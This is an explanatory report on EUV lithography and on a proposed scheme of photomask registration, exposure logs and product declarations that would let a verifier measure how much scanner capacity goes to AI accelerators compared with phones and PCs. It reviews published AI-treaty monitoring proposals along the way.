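# Tracking photomasks and exposures to measure which products use EUV lithography

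## EUV scanners, photomasks and the products they print

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light of a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips. These chips include AI accelerators, which train and run AI models in data centres, as well as phone processors, PC processors and memory. ASML of the Netherlands makes all EUV scanners, the machines that do the printing. Several researchers have therefore proposed using the scanners to limit or monitor the supply of AI hardware. However, a limit on scanners would restrict the supply of chips for phones and laptops as well as accelerators.

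Photomask and exposure accounting would be a way to tell these uses apart. Every pattern a scanner prints comes from a photomask, a physical plate that a mask shop makes for a particular chip design. A chipmaker would register each EUV photomask, log each exposure made with it, and declare what kind of product the chips go into. An outside body, the verifier, would check the declarations. No published proposal appears to specify the whole scheme. Chip factories already have many of its parts for other purposes, but judgments about how well those parts would work here rest mostly on reasoning from how the factories operate.

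### One wafer, one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its 2025 annual report, lists seven steps for making one layer: depositing a material on the wafer, coating it with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, printing the pattern, baking and developing the resist, etching, in some cases implanting ions, and removing the leftover resist. The factory then starts on the next layer. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

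A wafer usually moves through the factory in a sealed carrier with up to 24 others, as part of a batch called a lot. Software called the manufacturing execution system (MES) stores the lot's route, an ordered list of hundreds of operations. It selects the recipe for each operation and records when the lot has completed it.

When a lot reaches an EUV layer, it goes to a scanner attached to a coating and developing machine called the track. The track spreads photoresist over each wafer and bakes it, while the scanner loads the mask that the recipe specifies. An EUV mask is a patterned mirror. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) explains that air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Lasers produce the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second.

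Before printing, the scanner locates alignment marks from earlier layers on the wafer and maps the height of the wafer's surface to keep the image in focus. The new pattern has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, since a wire that misses the contact beneath it may ruin the chip.

During exposure, a strip of light sweeps across the mask, and the optics project the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. Each sweep prints one rectangle, called the exposure field, which measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres on the EUV scanners now in mass production. According to ASML, the machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until copies cover the wafer. A standard 300-millimetre wafer takes roughly 80 to 100 fields, counting partial ones at the edge. A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. The largest accelerator dies fill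 nearly a whole field, while about eight typical phone processors fit in one. An EUV pass is one wafer's trip through the scanner with one mask, including all its fields.

The wafer returns to the track, which bakes it again and washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil on the surface. Factories check for mistakes at this point because the material underneath is still intact. ASML sells instruments that measure focus and overlay (how well the new layer lines up with the ones below) on the resist before etching. Factories usually check a sample of wafers from each lot. If the results are within tolerance, the lot moves on to the etcher. Otherwise, the factory can strip the resist, recoat the wafers and print the layer again with the same mask. Engineers call this rework, and it complicates any accounting based on exposures because a reworked wafer uses two exposures for one layer but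 yields no extra chips.

### Why the label might go on the mask

ASML says a complete chip takes 100 or more rounds of printing. *The Lithography Loophole* (Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) counts more than 80 lithography steps for a logic chip of the 7-nanometre generation. Each layer has its own pattern, so it needs one or more masks of its own. The masks for all the layers make up the chip's mask set, and only some of them are EUV masks.

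The reason lies in the Rayleigh criterion, the formula for the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the critical dimension, λ the wavelength, NA the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the optics gather) and k₁ a factor that depends on the process. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for its standard EUV machines, whose NA is 0.33. That implies a k₁ of about 0.32. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. With the same k₁ their resolution would be about 46 nanometres, and in practice engineers get it a little below 40. Transistors and the lowest levels of wiring can need finer detail than that. The wiring higher in the stack is far coarser, so chipmakers have no reason to use their most expensive machines for it. DUV machines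 therefore print most layers even in the most advanced chips.

A mask carries one fixed pattern, so the mask for the third wiring level of a phone processor cannot print the fourth level of the same processor, or the third level of any other chip. A scanner can print from any mask made to its format. It can process a batch of accelerator wafers and then a batch of phone processor wafers with only a change of mask and recipe. A label on a scanner can therefore be no more specific than something like "advanced logic", whereas a label on a mask can identify a design. Masks are also few enough and expensive enough for a chipmaker to keep close track of them anyway. The lithographer Harry Levinson told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that an EUV mask blank, the unpatterned plate, costs about $100,000.

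Masks correspond closely but imperfectly to products. Several small designs can share one mask, which is common for prototypes. A design made in high volume may need duplicate masks for the same layer. One design can also be used in more than one product, as when a company sells the same graphics die on a gaming card and a data-centre board.

ASML's newest scanners, the High NA models, have a numerical aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nanometres, but their exposure field is only half the usual size. A die that fills a standard field therefore needs two side-by-side exposures for each layer they print, normally from two masks. Larger masks would avoid this. In September 2026, TSMC and ASML announced an initiative to move from six-inch to 12-inch masks, which aims for a pilot line by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033 (TSMC, 2026). A mask register set up now would have to cover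 both sizes.

### Who runs EUV scanners

In 2025 Semiconductor Engineering counted five companies using EUV in high-volume production: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. TSMC, of Taiwan, is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. Its customers include Nvidia and Apple. Intel mainly makes processors it designs itself. SK hynix and Micron make memory. Samsung is both a foundry and a memory maker. According to DIGITIMES, it adopted EUV for logic chips in 2018 and for DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, in 2020.

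Most AI accelerators sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and costly form of DRAM, so any account of AI hardware should include memory. Memory makers have used EUV less than logic makers, but memory factories are increasingly matching logic factories in how intensively they use it, according to a Forbes report relayed by TrendForce.

Two more companies plan to adopt EUV. Rapidus, a Japanese foundry start-up, has installed a scanner in Hokkaido and plans mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, starting at about 6,000 wafers a month. The Taiwanese memory maker Nanya plans to use EUV in a new factory that will start its first wafers in the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Unveils Up to US$10.7B Fab 5A Investment Plan Through 2029* (2026).

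No Chinese chipmaker appears among them, because the Dutch government has barred exports of EUV scanners to China since 2019. Fedasiuk and Torres recount that the Chinese foundry SMIC was nevertheless selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, which it made without an EUV scanner by splitting a fine layer over two, three or four DUV exposures. This method is slow and wasteful, and chips made this way would not appear in a ledger of EUV exposures.

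### What a count of scanners leaves open

EUV scanners are comparatively easy to count because they have one supplier and few buyers. ASML shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The number of scanners and their speed limit how many wafers of EUV-made chips the world can produce, but they don't determine how that output is divided among products.

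A little algebra makes the gap plain. Let P be the number of EUV passes that a factory's scanners can make in a year. For each product, let w be the number of wafers and k the number of EUV passes per wafer. Then

k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ ≤ P

The scanner count helps to establish P, but a single inequality is not enough to determine each w. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a factory has 1.2 million passes a year and makes accelerators and phone processors, both of which need 20 passes per wafer. It can process 60,000 wafers a year. Before allowing for defects, those wafers could yield 3.6 million accelerators at about 60 large dies per wafer, or 36 million phone processors at about 600 small dies per wafer. Any mixture of the two fits the same number of scanners.

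A count of EUV scanners by site can usually separate logic from memory, because the largest manufacturers make them in separate factories, according to ASML. It cannot separate the products within either category. TSMC describes its coming A14 process as optimised for high-performance computing, smartphones and AI, so very different products may share a production line. In memory, a site count does not measure how much of a factory's DRAM is HBM. SK hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027, and *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (Garg, 2026) reports that memory makers are moving capacity from conventional DRAM to HBM. They can do this inside an existing factory without adding or removing scanners.

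TSMC's quarterly revenue breakdown is another source of evidence, but it measures scanner use only indirectly. For the second quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) attributed 66% of its revenue to high-performance computing and 22% to smartphones. High-performance computing includes PC and server processors as well as AI accelerators. Revenue also depends on prices, so if an accelerator wafer sells for more than a phone wafer with the same number of EUV passes, accelerators' share of revenue will overstate their share of scanner use.

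The split by process generation has a different weakness, since AI chips and phone processors can belong to the same generation. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that 3-nanometre chips brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter and 33% in the third, while the 2-nanometre share rose from 3% to 8%. TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) cites analysts who credit the growth at 3 nanometres to AI and high-performance computing, particularly Nvidia's Rubin platform. This is useful evidence of the trend, but the product mix is still inferred from sales.

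The division of EUV passes among products matters more while scanners are scarce. Ehsan (2026) reports in *ASML Says Its Customers Want More Machines Than It Can Build* that demand for ASML's machines exceeds what it can build through 2028. Where EUV capacity limits a factory's output, using a pass on one product leaves less capacity for others.

### From mask to product

Measuring the division directly would require linking each mask to its exposures, the lots exposed, the finished dies and the declared product. The register would identify the mask and the design it belongs to. The scanner's log would show when the machine used that mask, and the MES would show which lot was on the machine at the time. That lot then spends weeks or months in further processing before the factory tests the wafers and cuts them into dies, some of which fail. The working dies go to a packaging plant, perhaps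 in another country and under another owner, before they become part of a product that a customer would recognise, such as an accelerator or a phone.

The links in the middle of the chain are probably the most reliable, because the factory itself depends on them. An engineer tracing a defect needs to know which mask and which scanner printed the bad lot. The links at the ends are less reliable. The scanner and the MES can operate without any record of what a chip is for, so the product label on a mask begins as a statement by the chipmaker or its customer. Once the dies have left the factory, the chipmaker may have no record of where they went.

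## Proposals for monitoring chip production and what they say about EUV use

Researchers have written about monitoring chip factories since at least 2023, usually as part of a larger plan for an international agreement on AI. Their main aim is to stop anyone from secretly stockpiling AI chips, which requires counting the AI chips that leave the factories and tracking them afterwards. They don't need to know how a factory divides its EUV passes among accelerators, phone processors and PC chips, and they mostly don't ask. But some of the rules they propose would be hard to enforce without that knowledge.

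### Counting what a factory makes

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives one of the more detailed accounts of monitoring inside a factory. Baker imagines a treaty whose members must report to an international organisation every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory and every machine that makes such chips. A country could cheat by declaring its machines truthfully but under-reporting their output. To catch this, Baker suggests measuring production with instruments on the machines or their power supply. Inspectors would also check the factory's purchases for undeclared materials and watch the exits for undeclared chip shipments. A country might instead hide extra machines inside a declared factory, so Baker also suggests inspecting the floor and checking the building's layout for secret rooms.

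Baker presents this as an illustration of what methods from nuclear arms control could achieve, and says it is not a policy suggestion. Baker estimates that the instruments, combined with several other measures, could have at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempted violation. The estimate is not based on a trial in a chip factory.

These measures mostly track quantity. A counter on an EUV scanner would record how many wafers went through it, but not which products were on them. Tracking purchases has the same limitation, because accelerators and phone processors can start from the same kind of blank wafer and use the same photoresist. Inspections at the exits are more promising, since an inspector could open a carrier and look at finished wafers, but Baker does not explain how the inspector would recognise an AI chip among other large chips. The scanner counter is close to what exposure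 accounting needs, and would produce a basic exposure log if it also recorded which mask was in the machine.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests continuous video of key machines to build a directory of who owns each AI chip. Shavit credits the video idea to Baker's work. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and check what their owners had used them for. Shavit thinks counting the chips may be fairly straightforward, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below.

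Video would be less useful for telling products apart. Wafers reach an EUV scanner in sealed carriers and masks arrive in closed pods, so the footage would show that the scanner was busy and perhaps how many carriers it took in. To learn which design was being printed, someone would have to read the identifiers on the carrier and the pod and look them up in the factory's own records.

Shavit also proposes a chain of custody for wafers and dies. If any went missing on the way to the packaging plant, the last holder would be responsible. This would help with the final steps from mask to product, where a chipmaker may lose track of its dies. However, the custody record begins only after the last EUV pass, and because it covers only AI chips, someone must already have decided which wafers to follow.

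*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method, in which inspectors would use a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could make. How useful this is depends on where an agreement sets its cap. The invented factory in the previous section could make at most 3.6 million accelerators a year, so the scanner count alone would prove compliance if the factory's cap were 4 million, but not if it were 1 million. Under the lower cap, the factory could be complying by making 1 million accelerators and 26 million phone processors, or violating the agreement by making 3.6 million accelerators and no phone processors, and the scanner count would be the same.

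Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could examine a sample of chips partway through production to check that they contain any security features an agreement requires. They acknowledge that a country could evade inspections by concealing manufacturing capacity.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a much longer list of measures, several of which concern production. Key companies in the supply chain would register their facilities with a central verifier, and firms would document whenever components are transferred or stored. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that each factory has the capacity it claims and is not making or distributing chips without authorisation.

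The main text describes each of these measures in only a sentence or two. Scher and Thiergart refer to "various methods" of tracking production without choosing among them. Their registry would show a verifier which factories exist, but not what each one prints. They also assume that a major state might cheat and be willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. A factory's own records would then be weak evidence unless the verifier could check them independently.

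### Rules that depend on the product

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text of a treaty that would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to restrict large-scale AI training and some AI research. Under Article VI, the treaty's technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes AI chips or might be making them. Monitoring would start at the fabrication of logic and HBM and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in a declared data centre. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would have to stop. The treaty's executive council could also limit the total number of AI chips made each year.

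Several of these provisions work only if someone can tell AI chips from other chips during production. A factory that had to stop making AI chips could keep making phone processors, but inspectors would have to confirm that it was making nothing else. An annual limit on AI chips requires counting them separately from other chips. Scher and colleagues write that if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures prove infeasible, one option is to ban all new AI chips. Inspectors would still need to check that the remaining factories were making only non-AI chips.

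Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to be easy to distinguish from smartphone chips, though they acknowledge in their notes to Article VI that some of the same processes make both. Today's AI chips have a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. In the same notes, however, Scher and colleagues compare chip factories with the missile plants covered by the 1987 INF Treaty, where inspectors could watch the gates and weigh or sometimes X-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. They consider chips more complicated to monitor because a chip's appearance reveals so little about what it does. Chips are also much easier to carry out of a factory. One wafer carrier could hold about 1,500 large accelerator dies and would fit in the boot of a car.

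Both judgments can be right, but at different stages of production. The packaging plant adds the HBM after the last EUV pass, so HBM helps to identify a finished accelerator but not a wafer waiting for the scanner. The matrix circuits are part of the silicon, but an inspector would need the design file or a microscope to find them. The treaty text does not resolve the matter because it leaves the definitions of AI chips and production facilities, and the methods for monitoring them, to an annex still to be written.

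*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes an option closer to mask accounting, in which inspectors would verify that a factory makes no more than a set number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs. Enforcing a rule about designs would practically require checking masks, but the two-sentence entry does not explain what the inspectors would examine.

The wider literature has the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their measures into categories. It lists production tracking in six proposals, factory inspections in three and production caps in two. One of the three with inspections, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also includes production tracking and a registry of chip locations. No category covers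 how a factory divides its output among products. Because the categories group similar measures together, a broad one could hide a more specific idea. Still, neither Article VI nor Baker's appendix on chip accounts mentions photomasks or exposure logs, and no proposal from 2026 appears to either.

Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about tracking new chips because so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce HBM, and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave implementation details to later work. With so few companies, a verifier can reach every factory more easily. But it may be harder to track how each factory divides its EUV use among products, because a single company prints chips for many kinds of customer.

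### The dispute over who may buy scanners

Governments could also try to control AI hardware earlier, by deciding who may buy a scanner. In mid-2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, who co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, argued for this in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant. They wanted far broader export restrictions on ASML, which would let it sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely, sustainably, peacefully and under democratic control. Their primary target was Terafab, a chip venture that Elon Musk is planning. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has had contact with Musk about the project, according to Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*.

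In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, Paul van Gerven (2026), an editor at the trade publication Bits&Chips, agreed that their concerns were justified and that AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight, but rejected their remedy, arguing that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

The test that Maheshwari and Barten propose would work best for a scanner buyer that develops AI itself. If Terafab made chips for Musk's AI business, the government could judge the owner of the scanners and the user of the chips together. TSMC is a harder case because its customers, or their customers, build the AI models. A licence based on TSMC's conduct would not cover them, and refusing TSMC a scanner would affect every kind of chip it makes.

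Another problem is that the government approves a sale only once, but the scanner may run for many years and switch products many times. Exposure records would let the government attach continuing conditions to a licence, such as a limit on the share of EUV passes that go to accelerators. They could be equally useful for the kind of international agreement van Gerven prefers.

Two other disputes about ASML in 2026 are mainly about China. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, criticised a US bill that could stop ASML from doing any business there. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV system could be operating in China. ASML denied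 that one had reached the country. An unrecorded scanner is a basic concern for exposure accounting, because its work would be missing from any account of EUV use.

### A possible scheme in five records

Together, the proposals include registers of factories and finished chips, and Baker's imagined treaty adds a declaration of machines. They largely omit the steps in between and do not specify what unit would measure a factory's EUV work, which record would connect that work to a design, who would state what the design is for, or how often the factory would report.

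The sequence below is reconstructed from parts of these proposals and from the way chip factories operate. It does not come from any one source. The numbering runs from the machine to the product, which is not always the order in which companies would file.

1. The scanner register lists every EUV scanner. ASML files an entry when it ships a machine, and the chipmaker confirms the entry once it has installed the machine. The entry contains the serial number, model, numerical aperture and location, along with the starting value of any counter the verifier will use to measure total passes. Both companies report later moves and upgrades, and the chipmaker reports when it retires the machine. With two companies filing, neither could falsify an entry without the other's help. The nearest published precedent is the duty to declare chip-making machines in Baker's imagined treaty.

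2. The mask register lists every EUV mask, including duplicates and masks for test chips. The mask shop files an entry when it finishes a mask, before delivery. The entry gives the mask's identifier, the design and layer it belongs to, the customer and a hash of the pattern file. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes but does not reveal what is in it. The chipmaker then reports when the mask arrives, when it goes out for repair and when it is destroyed or retired. If the chipmaker owns the mask shop, all of this information comes from one company, and the verifier needs another way to check it.

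3. The exposure log has one line for each EUV pass. The line identifies the scanner, mask, lot and wafer, and gives the time, the number of fields printed and whether the pass was rework. The scanner and the manufacturing execution system generate this information during production, and the chipmaker files it, perhaps daily. It could send the verifier every line, or it could send only totals and a hash of the full log, which would stay at the factory for inspectors. The choice would depend largely on how much the chipmaker is prepared to disclose.

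4. The product declaration assigns each design to a product type. At a foundry, the customer that designed the chip files it and the foundry countersigns. A company that makes its own designs files for itself. The declaration is due before the factory prints the first production wafer. It contains the design code from the mask register, the product type, the size of the die, the number of dies in a field and the planned package, including any HBM. If the same die will go into more than one product, the filer estimates the split and corrects it after the chips are sold. All this requires an agreed definition of each product type, which the annex to Article VI would also need for AI chips.

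5. The reconciliation is the verifier's own record. At the end of each quarter the verifier compares the other records with one another, and with physical quantities such as wafers bought and dies shipped, much as nuclear inspectors compare what enters and leaves a plant. The result states the number of passes for each product type and lists every discrepancy with the chipmaker's explanation.

Shared identifiers link the records. The scanner's serial number links a line in the log to the scanner register, the mask's identifier links that line to the mask register, and the design code links the mask register to the product declaration. If any of these links is missing, the verifier cannot assign the logged pass to a product.

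For example, the invented factory can make 1.2 million passes a year, or 300,000 a quarter. Suppose its scanner counters show 300,000 passes for the quarter but the log contains only 299,400. The verifier looks up the masks and designs and assigns 120,000 passes to accelerators, 150,000 to phone processors, 24,000 to PC processors and 5,400 to test wafers. Accelerators therefore account for about 40% of the factory's EUV use.

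The missing 600 passes are only 0.2% of the total, but at 20 passes per wafer they would be enough for 30 wafers, or about 1,800 accelerators before accounting for defects. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as a counter that includes aborted exposures when the log does not. The verifier would have to ask the chipmaker for the reason and then find a way to test the answer.

An authority would also need the power to demand these filings. The Dutch government could make them a condition of new export licences, but that alone would not cover the scanners that chipmakers already own. For those, the countries where the factories are located would probably need their own laws or a joint agreement. Governments could introduce the records in stages. With only the scanner register and the counters, a verifier would know the total number of passes. Adding the mask register and the exposure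 log would show how many passes each design received, even if the verifier knew the designs only by code.

The product declaration is the easiest record to falsify without contradicting the others. A company could register all the masks for an accelerator and log every exposure correctly, but declare the design as a PC processor. The scanner counters, mask identifiers and wafer count would still agree.

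## Registering photomasks

Blank suppliers, mask shops and chipmakers already keep most of the information a mask register needs, because a faulty mask can spoil every wafer it prints. But each company holds only its own records, and no outside body combines them.

### From blank to scrapped plate

An EUV mask starts as a blank, a coated glass plate six inches (152 millimetres) square. The glass hardly expands when it warms up, so heat from the light does not distort the pattern. *EUV Masks*, a page from the Japanese mask maker Toppan, describes the coatings: dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum that reflect EUV light, a thin cap of ruthenium that protects them, and a top layer that absorbs the light and will carry the circuit pattern.

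A manufacturer can mark a mask blank with a unique code before it is patterned. *Mask blank glass substrate manufacturing method, mask blank manufacturing method* (Kurikawa, Kasahara and Okubo, 2010), a US patent that belongs to the blank maker Hoya, describes using a laser to melt tiny pits into each glass plate, outside the area that affects printing. The pits can form a square code like a QR code, which the supplier links to its measurements of that plate, including the positions of any defects. The patent shows that a maker can mark a blank without creating dust that would ruin it, though it does not prove that Hoya marks its EUV blanks this way.

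A blank's defects could also help to identify it. A flaw buried in the reflective layers is very hard to remove, so a mask shop may shift the whole pattern until an absorbing shape covers it. This requires an accurate map of the defects. *Specification of Fiducial Marks for EUV Mask Blank* (2010), a standard from the chip industry trade association SEMI, covers the reference marks that serve as a coordinate system for defects. A verifier with the supplier's original map could have a mask inspected again and check whether the flaws were in the same places. A set of buried flaws would be much harder to reproduce than a code, which someone could copy onto another plate fairly easily. The method is limited because suppliers are trying to make blanks with no flaws.

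The chipmaker's order creates the next record. SEMI (2012) defines a file format, P10, in which a customer's software can send an order to a mask shop and the shop can return its measurements and qualification data. P10 files would be a convenient source for a register, but few chipmakers had adopted the format a decade after its introduction, although mask shops supported it early on. SEMI now lists the standard as inactive, though companies may still use it. A register would therefore need its own format and a way to import data from whatever each company uses.

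The mask shop then coats the blank with resist and draws the pattern with beams of electrons. In a 2023 survey, 95% of the industry experts who responded agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers, which draw with many beams at once (Fujimura and Willis, 2024, *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry*). The writer's job record is the most direct documentary link between a pattern and a plate, because it should show which file went onto which plate and when.

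After developing and etching the plate, the shop inspects it, usually by comparing its image with the pattern file or with another copy of the same die on the plate. It repairs the defects it can and inspects the plate again. The chipmaker may then print test wafers to qualify the mask for production. A repair brings the plate closer to the pattern file, so it doesn't need a new register entry. The repair record does help explain why two inspections of the same plate differ.

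Each finished mask needs a machine-readable mark. SEMI's T16 standard (2005) specifies a square code, called a Data Matrix, on the patterned side of the plate. SEMI's T11 standard (2002) is similar but covers DUV masks. T16 fixes the code's geometry and position but lets companies choose the format of the information in it, so two mask shops could give different plates the same number. A register could prevent this by putting a code for the mask shop in front of the shop's own number.

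The mask travels in two nested pods. Under SEMI's standard E152, the inner pod keeps particles off the pattern and the outer pod surrounds the inner one. According to Toppan, the pods have windows for identifying the mask, so a scanner can read the mask's mark while the mask stays protected. The pods have identifiers too, and PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard* describes how factory software checks a pod's identifier and contents. But a pod will hold many masks over its life, so its identifier is a poor substitute for the mask's own.

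During production the mask moves between storage, scanners and inspection tools, and sometimes goes for cleaning, either in the factory or at a company such as Toppan. Eventually the chipmaker replaces it because of damage, wear or a design change. The chipmaker can leave the old mask on a shelf, but a verifier needs to know whether anyone could still print with it. Stripping off the pattern may still leave usable glass. Kurikawa and colleagues describe removing the films from a blank and applying new ones, and they note that polishing the edge of the glass deletes the mark. A register should therefore count a plate as destroyed only when someone has broken the glass, and should treat recycled glass as a new blank with a link to the old one.

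### Few suppliers and many in-house mask shops

EUV blanks come almost entirely from two Japanese companies. Eastmoney's *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (2026), which relays Korean media reports, gives Hoya 70% to 75% of the market and AGC 20% to 25%. Samsung used to buy about 80% of its blanks from Hoya and 20% from AGC, but quality problems at AGC and changes in specifications have pushed Hoya's share of its purchases above 90%. Samsung is in the final stage of evaluating blanks from S&S Tech of South Korea, which may become a third supplier. Hoya acknowledges in its *Review of Operations* that its customers may gradually start buying from several suppliers.

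This concentration makes the blank suppliers good candidates for outside witnesses. Two companies could report nearly every EUV blank that enters the supply chain, with its serial number and its buyer's name. Samsung will use about 5,500 EUV blanks in 2026, or about 15 a day, according to Eastmoney. Samsung's simulations predict growth of around 25% a year for the next three years, which would raise its use to about 10,700 a year, or 29 a day. A database can easily handle that many entries, but making sure that each one is true is harder.

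Mask-making machines also come from few suppliers. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* estimates, using data from about 2021, that the Japanese companies JEOL and NuFlare have a 91% share in electron-beam lithography tools. That category includes machines that write directly onto wafers, so the figure is only a rough guide to their share of mask writers. The main suppliers of multi-beam writers are NuFlare and IMS Nanofabrication of Austria. Intel, the majority owner of IMS, sold about 10% of it to TSMC in 2023, so two of the chipmakers that a verifier would want to check have owned part of a company that could help check them.

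Lasertec, another Japanese company, makes most of the inspection tools that use EUV light. These tools perform actinic inspection, which examines the mask with the same wavelength that the scanner uses and can reveal flaws under the surface that other light misses. The experts in Fujimura and Willis's survey estimated that 30% of EUV masks went through actinic inspection in 2023 and predicted 63% for 2026.

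A merchant mask shop, one that sells to other companies, would be a better source of information than any of these suppliers because it handles both the plate and the pattern, but often no such shop is involved in making the masks that matter most here. Wang (2026) reports in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says* that manufacturers are sending more conventional masks to outside suppliers while keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house. This account comes from Tekscend, Toppan's renamed mask business, which has an interest in describing a growing market for outsourcing but no obvious reason to exaggerate how much EUV work it fails to win.

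Secrecy is one reason to keep mask-making in-house, particularly for memory makers. Another is that chipmakers with their own mask shops have an advantage in using curved mask shapes, because the lithography and mask teams have to work closely together, according to Jeon, a panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations*. A rule that forced chipmakers to use merchant shops would therefore take away this advantage as well as their privacy.

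When a chipmaker makes its photomasks in-house, no outside company sees the pattern being written onto the plate. Hoya could confirm that it sold Samsung a certain blank, but it would not know whether Samsung had used it for a phone processor, a memory chip or a test pattern. The verifier would therefore have strong evidence of how many plates there are, but weak evidence of what is on them.

Industry surveys cover mask production and sales but don't identify individual masks. Ten mask makers reported making about 559,000 masks of all kinds in the year to June 2020, and SEMI's *Photomask Characterization* includes merchant shops' unit sales and a demand forecast by type of lithography. A verifier could use figures like these to estimate how large a national register should be, but no one could hold a company to its answers in an anonymous survey.

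### What an entry would contain

The entry below describes a hypothetical mask for a phone processor and is based on these existing records. The last column gives the best evidence available outside the chipmaker.

| Field | Invented example | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mask identifier | Shop 07, plate 31842 | Merchant mask shop, if there is one |
| Blank serial number | H-2270916 | Blank supplier's sales record |
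| Design code | D-4471 | The customer, at a foundry |
| Layer and revision | Second wiring level, revision B | The customer, for revisions it ordered |
| Pattern hash | 64-character code | Recalculation during an inspection |
| Dies per field | 8 | Examination of the plate or a printed wafer |
| Declared product | Phone processor | The customer's declaration |
| First use | 14 March 2027 | The scanner's log |
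| Destruction | Empty until retirement | An inspector at the destruction |

The serial number of the mask blank ties the entry to a piece of glass that another company made. Without it, a chipmaker that makes its own masks could register a mask that doesn't exist, or make two and register only one, and no outside company would have records showing the discrepancy.

Comparing the number of EUV masks registered for a design with the number its process needs can also reveal missing entries. According to Eastmoney, Samsung's logic processes need 15 or 16 EUV masks at 4 nanometres, about 20 at 3 nanometres and 25 to 27 at 2 nanometres. If a Samsung 2-nanometre design had only 18 EUV masks in the register, some would almost certainly be missing. Samsung's DRAM uses fewer, with four or five in the 1b generation, six or seven in 1c and about ten in 1d, which should enter production in the second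 half of 2027.

The number of masks shows which process a chip is made on, but not which product it is for. Samsung uses its 4-nanometre process for both phone processors and base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of HBM stacks. The mask sets for these two chips could contain the same number of EUV masks, even though one chip goes into a phone and the other sits beside an AI accelerator.

### Fixing a design with a hash

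A chipmaker can register a hash of each mask pattern file instead of the pattern itself, which it would not agree to put in an outside database. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. No one knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to make two files with the same code.

The chipmaker sends the verifier only the hash when it registers the mask. If an inspector picks that mask for a check months later, the chipmaker opens the pattern file on its own premises, and software that the inspector trusts recalculates the hash. If the two hashes match, the file is the one the chipmaker registered, not a harmless one it prepared after hearing about the inspection.

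A plain hash still gives a little away. Anyone who already has a copy of the file, such as a former contractor, could hash it and look for the code in the register. To prevent this, the chipmaker can add a long random number, r, before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ file)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means that one string follows the other, and c is the code that goes into the register. Cryptographers call c a commitment. The chipmaker keeps r secret and reveals it to the inspector along with the file. If it uses the same r for every copy of a mask, the copies will still have matching codes.

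The parties must also agree on which file to hash, because a layer exists in several forms. The customer sends the foundry a layout. The foundry distorts the shapes to compensate for printing errors, a step called optical proximity correction, and the mask shop then converts the result into a format for its writer. A hash of the customer's layout ties the mask to the design, while a hash of the corrected pattern is more useful for checking the physical mask. Registering both would take almost no extra work.

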